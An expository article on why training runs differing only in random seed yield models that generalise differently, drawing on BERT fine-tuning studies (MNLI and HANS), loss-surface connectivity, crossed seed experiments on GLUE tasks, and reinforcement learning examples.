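# Why identical training runs generalise differently: evidence from BERT, reinforcement learning and benchmark comparisons

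## What a random seed changes and how generalisation is tested

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, its weights or parameters. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a fairly small language model with 1.61 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights step by step. The program runs a small batch of examples through the network, computes a single number for how wrong the outputs were (the loss), works out for each weight whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the better direction. Then it takes the next batch. In its simplest form the update is

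$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ updates, $B_t$ for the batch, $\nabla L$ for the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and $\eta$ for the step size, or learning rate. A training run is one complete execution of this procedure, ending in one model. Language models usually go through at least two stages: a long pretraining on broad data, then fine-tuning, which continues the training on a narrower task.

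The starting weights $\theta_0$ and the sequence of batches are random, so repeating a run usually gives a different model. The standard test may not reveal the difference. When researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT a hundred times on the same data, the models scored almost alike on the standard test but very differently on sentences designed to expose models that only match words.

### What the seed controls

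Programs produce random numbers with a formula that turns a starting number, called the random seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence.

The generator first supplies the initial parameters. For a network trained from scratch, the program typically draws each weight from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width depends on how many connections feed the layer, as Summers and Dinneen (2021) explain in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. In fine-tuning, most of the initial parameters are pretrained weights that are the same in every run, so the seed sets the initial values of only the new weights added for the task.

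The seed also fixes the order of the training data. The program shuffles the training set, often before each pass through it, so runs with different seeds use the same examples in a different order. This matters because each update depends on the current weights, so the same batch changes the network differently early in training than it would later. Many training procedures add more randomness at every step. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units, which keeps the network from depending too heavily on a few of them, and data augmentation randomly alters the examples, for instance by flipping images left to right.

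Reinforcement learning has even more sources of randomness. A program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and learns from the rewards it receives. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the sources of randomness for an agent learning the Atari game Breakout. The agent explores by taking random actions, at first in every step and later in a tenth of its steps. The environment may be random too. In one version of the game, each step has a 25 per cent chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of using the one it chose. Because the agent's actions determine which data it learns from next, two agents that differ slightly early on soon train on different experience.

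Often a single number seeds every source of randomness in a training run, so changing the seed changes them all at once. To find out which source matters, experimenters give each its own seed and vary one while holding the rest fixed. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) did this 200 times for each source in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

### Why the same seed can still give two models

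Fixing every seed does not always make a training run repeatable. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. Graphics processors (GPUs), which handle most training, split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes and can combine the partial sums in a different order each time. NVIDIA's documentation page *Odds and Ends* lists routines with "truly random floating point rounding errors" from one run to the next.

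These errors are tiny. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003 per cent in the output of one operation. But the differences grow because every update starts from the result of the last. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that, with everything else held constant, runs on a GPU had different weights within 100 steps, while runs on an ordinary processor matched exactly. When Summers and Dinneen trained 100 image classifiers that differed only through GPU rounding, pairs of them gave different answers on 10.5 per cent of the test images. Five of the Breakout agents that Nagarajan and colleagues trained also shared every seed and differed only through rounding, and their final scores averaged 126.5 with a standard deviation of 15.7. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that rounding can also change the course of reinforcement learning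 in language models.

Most training software has a deterministic mode that forces a fixed order of operations but runs more slowly (by about 15 per cent in Summers and Dinneen's setting). This mode works on one machine, but PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the documentation of a widely used training library, warns that identical seeds may still give different results on different hardware or software versions. Donaghy and colleagues had to write their own library of arithmetic operations to get bit-for-bit agreement across chips. So when researchers call training runs identical, they normally mean that the runs share the same data, code and settings but may differ in seed and sometimes in rounding.

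### Familiar and unfamiliar test examples

The standard way to test a model is to set aside a random part of the data before training and score the model on it afterwards. This test is in-distribution because its examples come from the same process as the training examples. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ systematically from the training examples.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of cows, which stand on grass in most photographs. A network that has learned to detect grass will label nearly all the cows correctly in an in-distribution test, which uses a random sample of those photographs, but it will fail on a cow on a beach. Distinguishing this network from one that recognises the animal therefore requires an out-of-distribution test, such as photographs of cows on beaches. Drawings of cows would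 be another such test, and a network that does well on one may not do well on the other.

If every run learned the same shortcut, such as detecting grass, retraining would produce the same failure each time. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this kind of shared failure from underspecification. Its example of a shared failure is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks carry real information about the diagnosis, so a model must use them to get the best in-distribution score, and one would expect any well-trained run to do so. In underspecification, many models fit the training data and objective equally well but behave differently on other inputs. One test for it is to retrain with another seed and check whether out-of-distribution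 behaviour changes while the in-distribution score stays the same.

### Two rules that fit every training example

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. A network might learn to count, calling a string valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, or it might learn to check nesting. Write $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ for the number of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols. A string of length $n$ is properly nested if $o(n) = c(n)$ and $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$, so that nothing closes before it has opened. The researchers chose training strings for which both rules give the same label.

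| String | Valid by counting? | Valid by nesting? | Kind of string |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes | training and in-distribution test |
| `((()` | no | no | training and in-distribution test |
| `())(` | yes | no | out-of-distribution test only |

All 270 networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on in-distribution strings. On 1,000 strings that were valid under the counting rule but invalid under the nesting rule, 66 networks classified every string as valid and 28 classified at least 90 per cent as invalid. Most of the others fell between these two groups.

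Much of this contrast comes from differences in settings rather than seeds. The 270 networks varied in their number of layers and in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, and 61 of the 66 pure counters had only one layer. But Li and colleagues trained 15 networks for each combination of settings, using five sets of initial weights and three data orders. Among networks with the same settings, changing only the initial weights or only the data order often shifted out-of-distribution accuracy by ten percentage points or more, and in extreme cases by over ninety.

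The networks also did not always follow the two rules the experimenters had in mind. Of the 30 one-layer networks without weight decay, 18 judged the unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. That rule gets half of the invalid training strings wrong, so these networks cannot have been using it on familiar strings. The other 12 leaned towards counting. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports a similar split in networks that turn English statements into questions. Training loss and in-distribution accuracy were consistent across seeds, but with some seeds out-of-distribution accuracy kept rising and falling during training. In those runs, when training stops also affects which behaviour the finished model has.

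A standard epidemic model, which is far simpler than a neural network, illustrates how a seed can select one solution over another. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to the first weeks of an epidemic. It has two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious, but early case counts determine only the growth rate, $\beta - 1/D$. A $\beta$ of 0.5 with a $D$ of 4 gives growth of 0.25 a day, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.35 with a $D$ of 10. Both pairs fit the early data, but the first epidemic peaks with about 15 per cent of the population infected at once and the second with about 36 per cent. Training stops making progress once it reaches any pair that gives the right growth rate, and which pair it reaches depends on where it started. By changing only the starting value of $D$, D'Amour and colleagues got a wide variety of forecasts.

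### Spread across runs and noise in the test

Seed variance is the spread in results across runs that differ only in their random seed. Suppose five such runs score 84.0, 84.2, 84.4, 84.6 and 84.8 per cent in-distribution, and the same models score 35, 5, 65, 20 and 50 per cent out-of-distribution. The means are 84.4 and 35 per cent. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a run from the mean, is 0.3 points on the first test and 24 on the second. The range, from worst run to best, is 0.8 points on the first and 60 on the second. The range is harder to interpret because it tends to widen as runs are added. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained one image classifier 60,000 times and found a standard deviation of only 0.15 points but a range of 1.4 points.

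Test-set noise has another origin: the test contains a finite number of examples, and a different sample of equally good ones would have given a different score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. For a model that answers a share $p$ of all possible questions correctly, the score on $N$ of them has a standard deviation of

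$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

which comes to 5 percentage points here. A lead of 2 points is well within what the choice of questions could produce.

Retraining does not expose all of this noise, because if the 100 questions happen to be easy, every run scores too high and the runs still agree with each other. Wang therefore criticises error bars based only on repeated runs. The rest of the noise does show up between runs, where it looks like a difference in quality. If ten models would each answer 90 per cent of an endless supply of questions correctly, and their errors are independent, their scores on a test of 1,000 questions will scatter with a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, although none is better than the others. Jordan proves that, for this reason, the variance of test scores across runs overstates, on average, the variance in true accuracy. Testing the runs on fresh questions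 of the same kind helps to separate luck from quality, because a run that was merely lucky drops back towards the average.

Test-set noise cannot explain the parentheses result. With 1,000 test strings, the formula gives a sampling error of at most 1.6 points, while the gaps are over 90 points. Smaller gaps need to be compared with both the sampling error and the variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language models, the size of the benchmark implied a sampling error of plus or minus 3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

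Some models act or answer partly at random, so even one finished model gets a different score each time it is tested. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) measured this additional noise for reinforcement-learning agents in small grid worlds. The noise accounted for 16 per cent of the variance between seeds in final test success for agents with a memory component, and 37 per cent for agents without one. Yes-or-no judgements of whether a run had learned the task were much less stable. Replaying the same saved agents with new random draws changed the judgement for 8 of 30 runs.

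### Learning the task and extending it

Real differences between runs may lie in how well they learn the training task. The Breakout agents, for example, were trained and scored on the same game, and some played it better than others. Runs may also learn the task equally well but differ in how they extend what they learned to new inputs, as the parentheses networks did. Only the second kind is a difference in generalisation in the sense that underspecification describes.

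The in-distribution score is the first thing to check. If one run scores 90 per cent on familiar examples and another scores 60, a gap on unfamiliar ones may only mean that the weaker run learned less. That explanation is mostly ruled out if both score 90. All hundred BERT models had learned their task, but some runs barely learn theirs in deep reinforcement learning or when BERT trains on very small datasets.

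## One hundred BERT models fine-tuned on the same data

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same pairs of ordinary English sentences. They wanted to know whether a model's handling of grammar depends on its architecture and training data or on chance. Earlier experiments had found large differences between runs, but those used small networks, artificial tasks and training sets that deliberately left out the examples needed to reveal the correct rule.

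### BERT and the inference task

BERT is a network that Google researchers pretrained on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. The version in this study has about 110 million parameters. The pretraining program picked out 15 per cent of the word pieces in each passage and hid most of them, and the network was trained to predict the originals from the text on both sides (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). It was also trained to predict whether one passage followed another in the source.

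Fine-tuning BERT to classify sentences adds very few weights. BERT turns its input into a list of 768 numbers, and a new final layer, the classifier, multiplies them by its own weights to get a score for each label. With three labels, the classifier has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, about one for every 48,000 already in BERT. Training then adjusts both the new weights and BERT's existing ones.

The task was natural language inference. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must answer "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The training pairs came from MNLI, a collection that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) present in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has 433,000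 pairs, about 393,000 of them for training. The premises come from ten genres of speech and writing. According to *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), crowd workers read each premise and wrote a hypothesis for it. For the in-distribution test, McCoy and his co-authors used 9,815 other pairs from the same genres as the training pairs.

### Three shortcuts and the sentences that defeat them

A model can do well on MNLI without using much grammar. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for training pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and does not in 261. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about "not". That leaves 128 of the 393,000 training pairs as clear evidence against simple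 word matching.

The same paper introduced HANS, a test set for three shortcuts of this kind:

- **Word overlap:** the premise entails any hypothesis made of its words.
- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not imply "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply "The artist slept".

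If the premise is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctor", every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so a model that relies on word overlap will answer "entailment". But the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, because it swaps the subject and object. A model needs only a basic grasp of English grammar to get this right.

HANS has ten sentence templates for each shortcut, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template with different words to make 1,000 pairs, 30,000 in all. HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into "non-entailment", so a coin flip would score 50 per cent. A model that always followed the shortcuts would score 100 per cent on half of the pairs and 0 on the other half. Crowd workers, by contrast, got 75 per cent of the entailed pairs right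 and 77 per cent of the others, and three trained linguists averaged 97 per cent overall.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* tested one BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI, which scored 0 per cent on subject-object swaps. That result alone would suggest that BERT cannot handle such swaps after fine-tuning on MNLI.

### What the hundred runs did

On the in-distribution test, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. They also tended to make the same mistakes. All 100 were right on 66 per cent of the pairs. If errors were independent, even two models with 84 per cent accuracy would both be right on only about 71 per cent. On average, two models gave the same label on 93.1 per cent of the pairs. All 100 were wrong on 526 pairs, some of which are probably mislabelled in MNLI.

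The same models scored from 0 to 66 per cent on subject-object swaps. The table gives the results for all five templates on which the word-overlap shortcut fails.

| Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Lowest run (%) | Highest run (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| The judge behind the senator saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the senator. | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
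| The actors called the author who the judge saw. | The author called the judge. | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| The doctors saw the senator and the judge. | The senator saw the judge. | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| The senator was helped by the doctor. | The senator helped the doctor. | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All five templates together | | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |

Most of these runs failed. Their mean accuracy on subject-object swaps was far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and even the best run got a third of them wrong. The runs differed mainly in how often they followed the word-overlap shortcut, with some following it almost always and others only part of the time. The study did not find that some seeds produce a BERT that understands grammar and others one that matches words.

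Scores on the passive sentences in the fifth row hardly varied, because every run failed on them. Scores were also fairly steady elsewhere in HANS. Where the shortcuts give the right answer, every run scored at least 93 per cent on each of the three groups of pairs. Where they give the wrong answer, scores ranged from 1 to 14 per cent on the subsequence pairs and from 3 to 24 per cent on the constituent pairs. These figures are averages over templates, and one template varied much more, with scores from 14 to 70 per cent on premises such as "Unless the senators ran, the doctor called the judge", which does not imply that the senators ran.

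BERT's errors on HANS therefore include both kinds of failure that D'Amour and colleagues distinguish. Retraining BERT on MNLI with another seed would almost certainly not fix its errors on passive sentences, but its performance on subject-object swaps is underspecified and can change with the seed.

A run could also do better on the swaps by answering "non-entailment" more often to everything. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues reanalysed the same models in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) and did find that models that did better where a shortcut fails tended to do worse where it works. But the drop was small. Scores on word-overlap pairs whose second sentence follows from the first stayed between 93 and 98 per cent, while scores on pairs where it does not follow ranged over 50 points. The better runs must therefore have been telling the two kinds of pair apart to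 some extent.

### Test-set noise and questions that move together

With 1,000 pairs per template, the measured accuracy of a model whose true accuracy is 19 per cent has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The standard deviation between runs on subject-object swaps was 17 points, more than ten times as large, so the choice of test sentences cannot explain the spread.

The formula does assume that a model's errors on different questions are independent, and HANS breaks this assumption badly. Its 1,000 swap pairs are the same sentence pattern with different nouns and verbs, so a run that gets one wrong will probably get many others wrong too. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, measured how much this matters. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a run answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not. Over many seeds, the variance of accuracy on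 $N$ questions splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

The first sum is what the variance would be if each answer changed independently from run to run. The second comes from answers that change together. For BERT on the MNLI test, the standard deviation across ten seeds was 0.24 points, and independent changes alone would have produced 0.18. On HANS as a whole, the standard deviation was 1.51 points, but independent changes alone would have produced only 0.10, so they account for less than half a per cent of the variance.

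This supports the view that the runs really differ, since they get whole blocks of similar sentences right or wrong together. It also means that a score of 66 per cent on swaps is closer to one finding about one construction than to 1,000 separate findings, and the score may not carry over to swaps in longer or more natural sentences.

Zhou and colleagues report a much smaller spread on HANS than the table above does because they average over all 30 templates, half of which almost every run gets right. In their broader study, they trained eight kinds of model ten times each on MNLI together with an older inference dataset, and tested them on twelve diagnostic sets. Results on some of these sets were about as stable as on MNLI. The least stable results were on a test of numerical reasoning, where BERT averaged 39.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative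 of BERT with much more pretraining, had a higher average of 61.3 per cent, but its runs varied more, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with 0.17 on MNLI.

Most of the unstable sets were generated from rules by a program. On questions about quantities from real-world sources, BERT's standard deviation was only 0.6 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of variety in generated sentences, which fits their variance figures. This lack of variety means that diagnostic sets like HANS show the most extreme differences between runs.

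Scores on the unstable sets also rose and fell during training, so some of the spread might come from when training stopped. Zhou and colleagues tested this by using 80 per cent of each diagnostic set to choose the stopping point and the remaining 20 per cent to score the model. The differences between seeds remained. The standard deviation went from 1.57 to 1.51 points on HANS and from 3.5 to 2.6 on numerical reasoning, and it tripled on another set.

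### What differed between the runs

McCoy and colleagues varied only the classifier's starting weights and the data order. Every run began with the same pretrained BERT weights, so only the 2,304 parameters in the classifier started out different. These small changes were enough to move accuracy on swaps by 66 points.

The study cannot show how much the initial parameters matter, because the classifier's starting weights and the data order both changed in every run. Either could be responsible for most of the spread. Later work on BERT and small datasets examined this question. The other 110 million weights had the same starting values in every run. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating BERT's pretraining for each run would increase the variation.

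One of the earlier experiments they cite comes closer to separating the two causes. Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, trained 50,000 small networks to look up three-digit binary strings in tables and to chain two lookups, feeding the result of one table into another. Most networks learned the chains they had practised. The networks averaged 19.6 per cent on held-back inputs, although 0.75 per cent of them scored above 90 per cent. The researchers then took one set of starting weights that had led to perfect generalisation and one that had led to failure, and retrained 1,000 times from each. The two sets produced successful networks about equally often. In this task the outcome seems to have depended on the order of the examples and the timing of weight updates. The comparison covered only two starting points, in networks with no pretraining, so it provides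 little evidence about BERT's classifier.

Earlier experiments with artificial tasks showed the same contrast between familiar and unfamiliar tests. Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained 50 networks to replace each symbol in a sequence with three symbols from a matching alphabet. The training sequences had five to ten symbols, with no repeats. On new sequences of the same kind, all 50 networks scored between 99.7 and 99.9 per cent. On sequences of 11 to 15 symbols, they scored between 0.15 and 97.6 per cent. No seed was generally good, because the network that did best on long sequences did worst on sequences with repeated symbols, and the two scores had a correlation of −0.71 across the 50 runs.

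McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained networks to turn statements into questions. From examples such as "My walrus can giggle", a network could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These rules give different questions for "My walrus that will eat can giggle", and the training set had no questions formed from such sentences. The researchers trained 100 networks with different starting weights for each of six architectures, on two versions of the language. In one architecture, nearly every network moved the first auxiliary. In another, most networks did too, but one moved the main-clause auxiliary almost every time. The effect of the starting weights therefore depends partly on the architecture.

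### Do the runs settle in different minima?

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the variation comes from the shape of the loss surface. This surface is like a landscape in which each possible setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. A local minimum is a point from which every small step leads uphill. If MNLI barely distinguishes word matching from grammar, the surface may have many equally low minima that correspond to different behaviour, and small chance differences early in training could determine which one a run ends in. They did not examine the loss surface, so this was a conjecture.

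Juneja and colleagues did examine it, using the same 100 models and a property called linear mode connectivity. Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the weights of two trained networks. The weights along the straight line between them are

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, each weight is the average of the two networks' values. The networks are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the whole line. If the loss rises between them, they are separated by a barrier. Its height is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a linear interpolation between the two networks' losses. If both networks have a loss of 0.5 and their average has a loss of 0.8, the barrier is at least 0.3 high. There should be no barriers if all the runs settled in one valley. If different valleys explain the different behaviour on HANS, barriers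 should separate the models that behave differently there.

The researchers first took the five models that did best on the pairs that defeat word overlap and the five that did worst. The loss on MNLI stayed low between two of the best models and between two of the worst, but it tended to rise between one of the best and one of the worst. They then measured the barriers between all pairs of the 100 models and used an algorithm to sort the models into two groups. The sorting used only the loss on MNLI, so the HANS scores could not influence it. One group had 88 models, which averaged 30.1 per cent on the pairs that defeat word overlap. The other had 12, which averaged 9.6 per cent, and none scored above about 16 per cent.

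So the loss surface does reflect the models' behaviour, but the split into two groups accounts for only a little under 30 per cent of the variance in scores, as calculated from the group means and standard deviations. Within the larger group the standard deviation was still 11 points, against 12 for all the models together. A model's position relative to the two groups predicts its score better than membership alone, so the models vary more along a gradient than between two distinct types.

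Models in the larger group tended to do worse on pairs where the constituent shortcut gives the wrong answer, so they were not simply better at grammar. Juneja and colleagues interpret this as a difference in strategy, with the larger group using sentence structure, sometimes wrongly, and the smaller group treating a sentence more like an unordered set of words.

Similar groups appeared in a second task, deciding whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing. During fine-tuning on this task, models near the boundary between the groups sometimes drifted towards the larger group, but models well inside either group moved closer to its centre. Longer training would therefore be unlikely to move a run out of the word-matching group if it was already deep inside it.

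The groups also differ slightly in-distribution. On MNLI the larger one averaged 84.4 per cent and the smaller one 83.9, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points in each. The smaller groups may therefore contain runs that went slightly less well, which could explain their behaviour on unfamiliar sentences. For the MNLI models this seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because the 12 models stand out more clearly on HANS than on MNLI and the larger group does worse on the constituent pairs. It is more plausible for the Quora task, where the groups were further apart on the familiar test, relative to the spread within them, than on the unfamiliar one.

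The word "minima" may also be misleading. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between good and bad models along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant. Models joined by such a path are not in separate minima, even if the loss rises along the straight line between them. They are better pictured as lying on a winding valley floor, where the MNLI loss is almost the same everywhere but behaviour on HANS varies. This still supports the main part of the original explanation, that the training loss does little to steer a run towards one part of the valley floor rather than another.

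Changes to the training procedure can make the groups disappear. In one experiment, the researchers trained only the classifier, with BERT's weights fixed, before fine-tuning the whole network. The barriers shrank greatly, but the distribution of scores on the word-overlap pairs shifted only slightly. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa, the models did better on these pairs and showed no clear groups, even though the barriers between them were about as high as BERT's. Barriers and behaviour can therefore each change without much change in the other, and the two-group pattern may be specific to BERT and the usual way of fine-tuning it.

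McCoy and colleagues propose reducing the variation by using models with stronger built-in preferences for some solutions over others, or training sets that cover more kinds of sentence. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* had already tried the second approach, adding 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to MNLI. None of the added pairs was identical to a test pair, and a BERT model trained on the larger set did very well on HANS. Leaving some templates out of the added data gave mixed results on those templates. BERT's accuracy fell to 0 per cent on passive sentences that do follow from the premise, probably because all the passives in the added data were examples of non-entailment.

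## BERT on small datasets: separating starting weights from data order

McCoy and his co-authors varied BERT's starting weights and its data order together. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues gave each its own seed and trained BERT with every combination of the two seeds. Three of their four datasets were small, and some runs on those never learned the task.

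### Every set of starting weights with every data order

The experiment used the larger version of BERT, which has 24 layers and 340 million parameters, 2,048 of them in the new classifier. The tasks came from GLUE, a collection of nine tests of language understanding. The model had to judge whether one sentence implies another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (SST).

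On each of the three small datasets, Dodge and colleagues combined 25 sets of starting weights with 25 data orders, making 625 runs per dataset. On SST they used 15 of each, making 225 runs. All 2,100 runs used the same settings and went through the training data three times.

The results for one dataset form a grid, with a row for each set of starting weights and a column for each data order. The score in row $i$ and column $j$ can be written as

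$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how much better or worse starting weights $i$ do on average, and $b_j$ is the same for data order $j$. The last term, $e_{ij}$, is whatever remains. It includes any effect of that particular combination and other sources of chance such as dropout. With only one run in each cell, the grid cannot separate these.

Within a row the starting weights are constant, so $a_i$ does not contribute to the spread. If the standard deviation is $s$ over the whole grid and $s_{\text{row}}$ within a typical row, the starting weights account for about $1 - s_{\text{row}}^2/s^2$ of the variance. The same calculation with columns gives the share for data order.

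| Dataset | Training examples | Standard deviation, all runs | Same starting weights | Same data order | Share from starting weights | Share from data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 9% | 6% |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 10% | 6% |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 21% | 12% |
| SST | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0% | 27% |

The standard deviations are in points on a scale where a perfect score is 100. CoLA's measure is a correlation, on which random guessing scores 0. The shares are rough estimates from the published standard deviations. If anything, they are too high, because Dodge and colleagues averaged standard deviations over rows and columns, and averaging variances would have given a larger figure.

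Dodge and colleagues conclude that starting weights and data order contribute comparably. This is about right for the small datasets, but neither factor accounts for much of the variance by itself. On every dataset, about two thirds or more of the variance is in the leftover term. A set of starting weights that does well with one data order may do badly with another.

Later experiments fit this reading. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, repeated the crossed design on RTE with ten seeds of each kind, a corrected optimiser, and dropout tied to the data-order seed. Fixing the starting weights again left about as much spread as fixing the data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found much the same when training a language model from scratch. With five runs per condition, the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only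 the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances simply added up, varying both should have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) also reports that neither factor in pretraining predicts the outcome on its own.

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, designed a measure for factors that interact. They fine-tuned the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa with 1,000 labelled examples. For each factor, they took the average spread it caused with everything else fixed, subtracted the spread caused by the other factors, and divided by the total spread. A score above zero is supposed to mean that a factor matters more than all the others combined. On two-class tasks, data order averaged 0.25 and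 starting weights 0.19. Two factors with separate effects could not both outweigh everything else, but both can score above zero here because each factor's score includes effects it has only in combination with others. On tasks with more classes, the score for data order fell to −0.14.

Any small difference is probably enough to change how a run turns out, as GPU rounding alone did for Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers. If so, adding a second source of randomness changes the spread of results little, and the spread can't be cleanly divided between starting weights and data order.

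### Are some seeds better than others?

Dodge and colleagues compared the best and worst starting weights on each dataset, and the best and worst data orders. All eight differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the test overstates their significance because the seeds were picked after seeing the results. Even if 25 seeds were equally good, the luckiest and unluckiest would typically differ by enough to give a p-value of about 0.01. Five of the eight p-values are between 0.003 and 0.033, roughly what chance would produce. The other three, for starting weights on MRPC and RTE and for data order on SST, are much smaller.

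Some starting weights did well on several tasks. They can be compared across tasks because all four tasks have two labels, so the same 2,048 numbers fit every classifier. The weights from seed 12 ranked first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST. If the four rankings were unrelated, the chance of any of the 15 seeds tested on all four datasets finishing in the top three every time would be about one in 200. The result is therefore probably not a coincidence, but nobody has shown what is special about those weights, and they may only help a run avoid failing.

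In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) later tested five seeds on 13 tasks and found that none, including the popular choice of 42, was best on every task. Each seed set both the starting weights and the data order, so the experiment does not rule out that some starting weights are generally good.

### The best of several hundred runs

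The best BERT runs scored well above what earlier papers had reported for the same model. On some datasets they rivalled newer models with better pretraining.

| Model | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, higher of two earlier reports | 90.7 | 70.4 | 62.1 | 93.2 |
| BERT, best run in Dodge and colleagues | 91.4 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 95.1 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 83.8 | 63.6 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa | 90.9 | 86.6 | 68.0 | 96.4 |
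| ALBERT | 90.9 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 96.9 |

BERT beat all three newer models on MRPC. On CoLA, it beat XLNet and nearly matched RoBERTa, but it stayed far behind on RTE. Only the seed had changed, so a published ranking of these models could depend on how many times each team ran its own model.

The best score also overstates how good the best model is, because the run was chosen and scored on the same few hundred validation examples. Zhang and colleagues split the validation data in half, choosing a run on one half and scoring it on the other. As they chose from more runs, the score on the second half rose at first but eventually fell. They recommend choosing from five or ten runs.

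### Why some runs learn nothing

On the small datasets, the scores fell into two groups. Most runs in the lower group did no better than always predicting the most common label, and Dodge and colleagues call such runs failed. Much of the spread in the first table therefore comes from whether runs failed, and less from differences among the successful ones. Failures usually showed early, so Dodge and colleagues suggest starting many runs and dropping the worst, which saves computing time but does not prevent failures. With enough computing time for 20 full runs on MRPC, the best plan was to start 41 and continue only 11 after 30 per cent of training.

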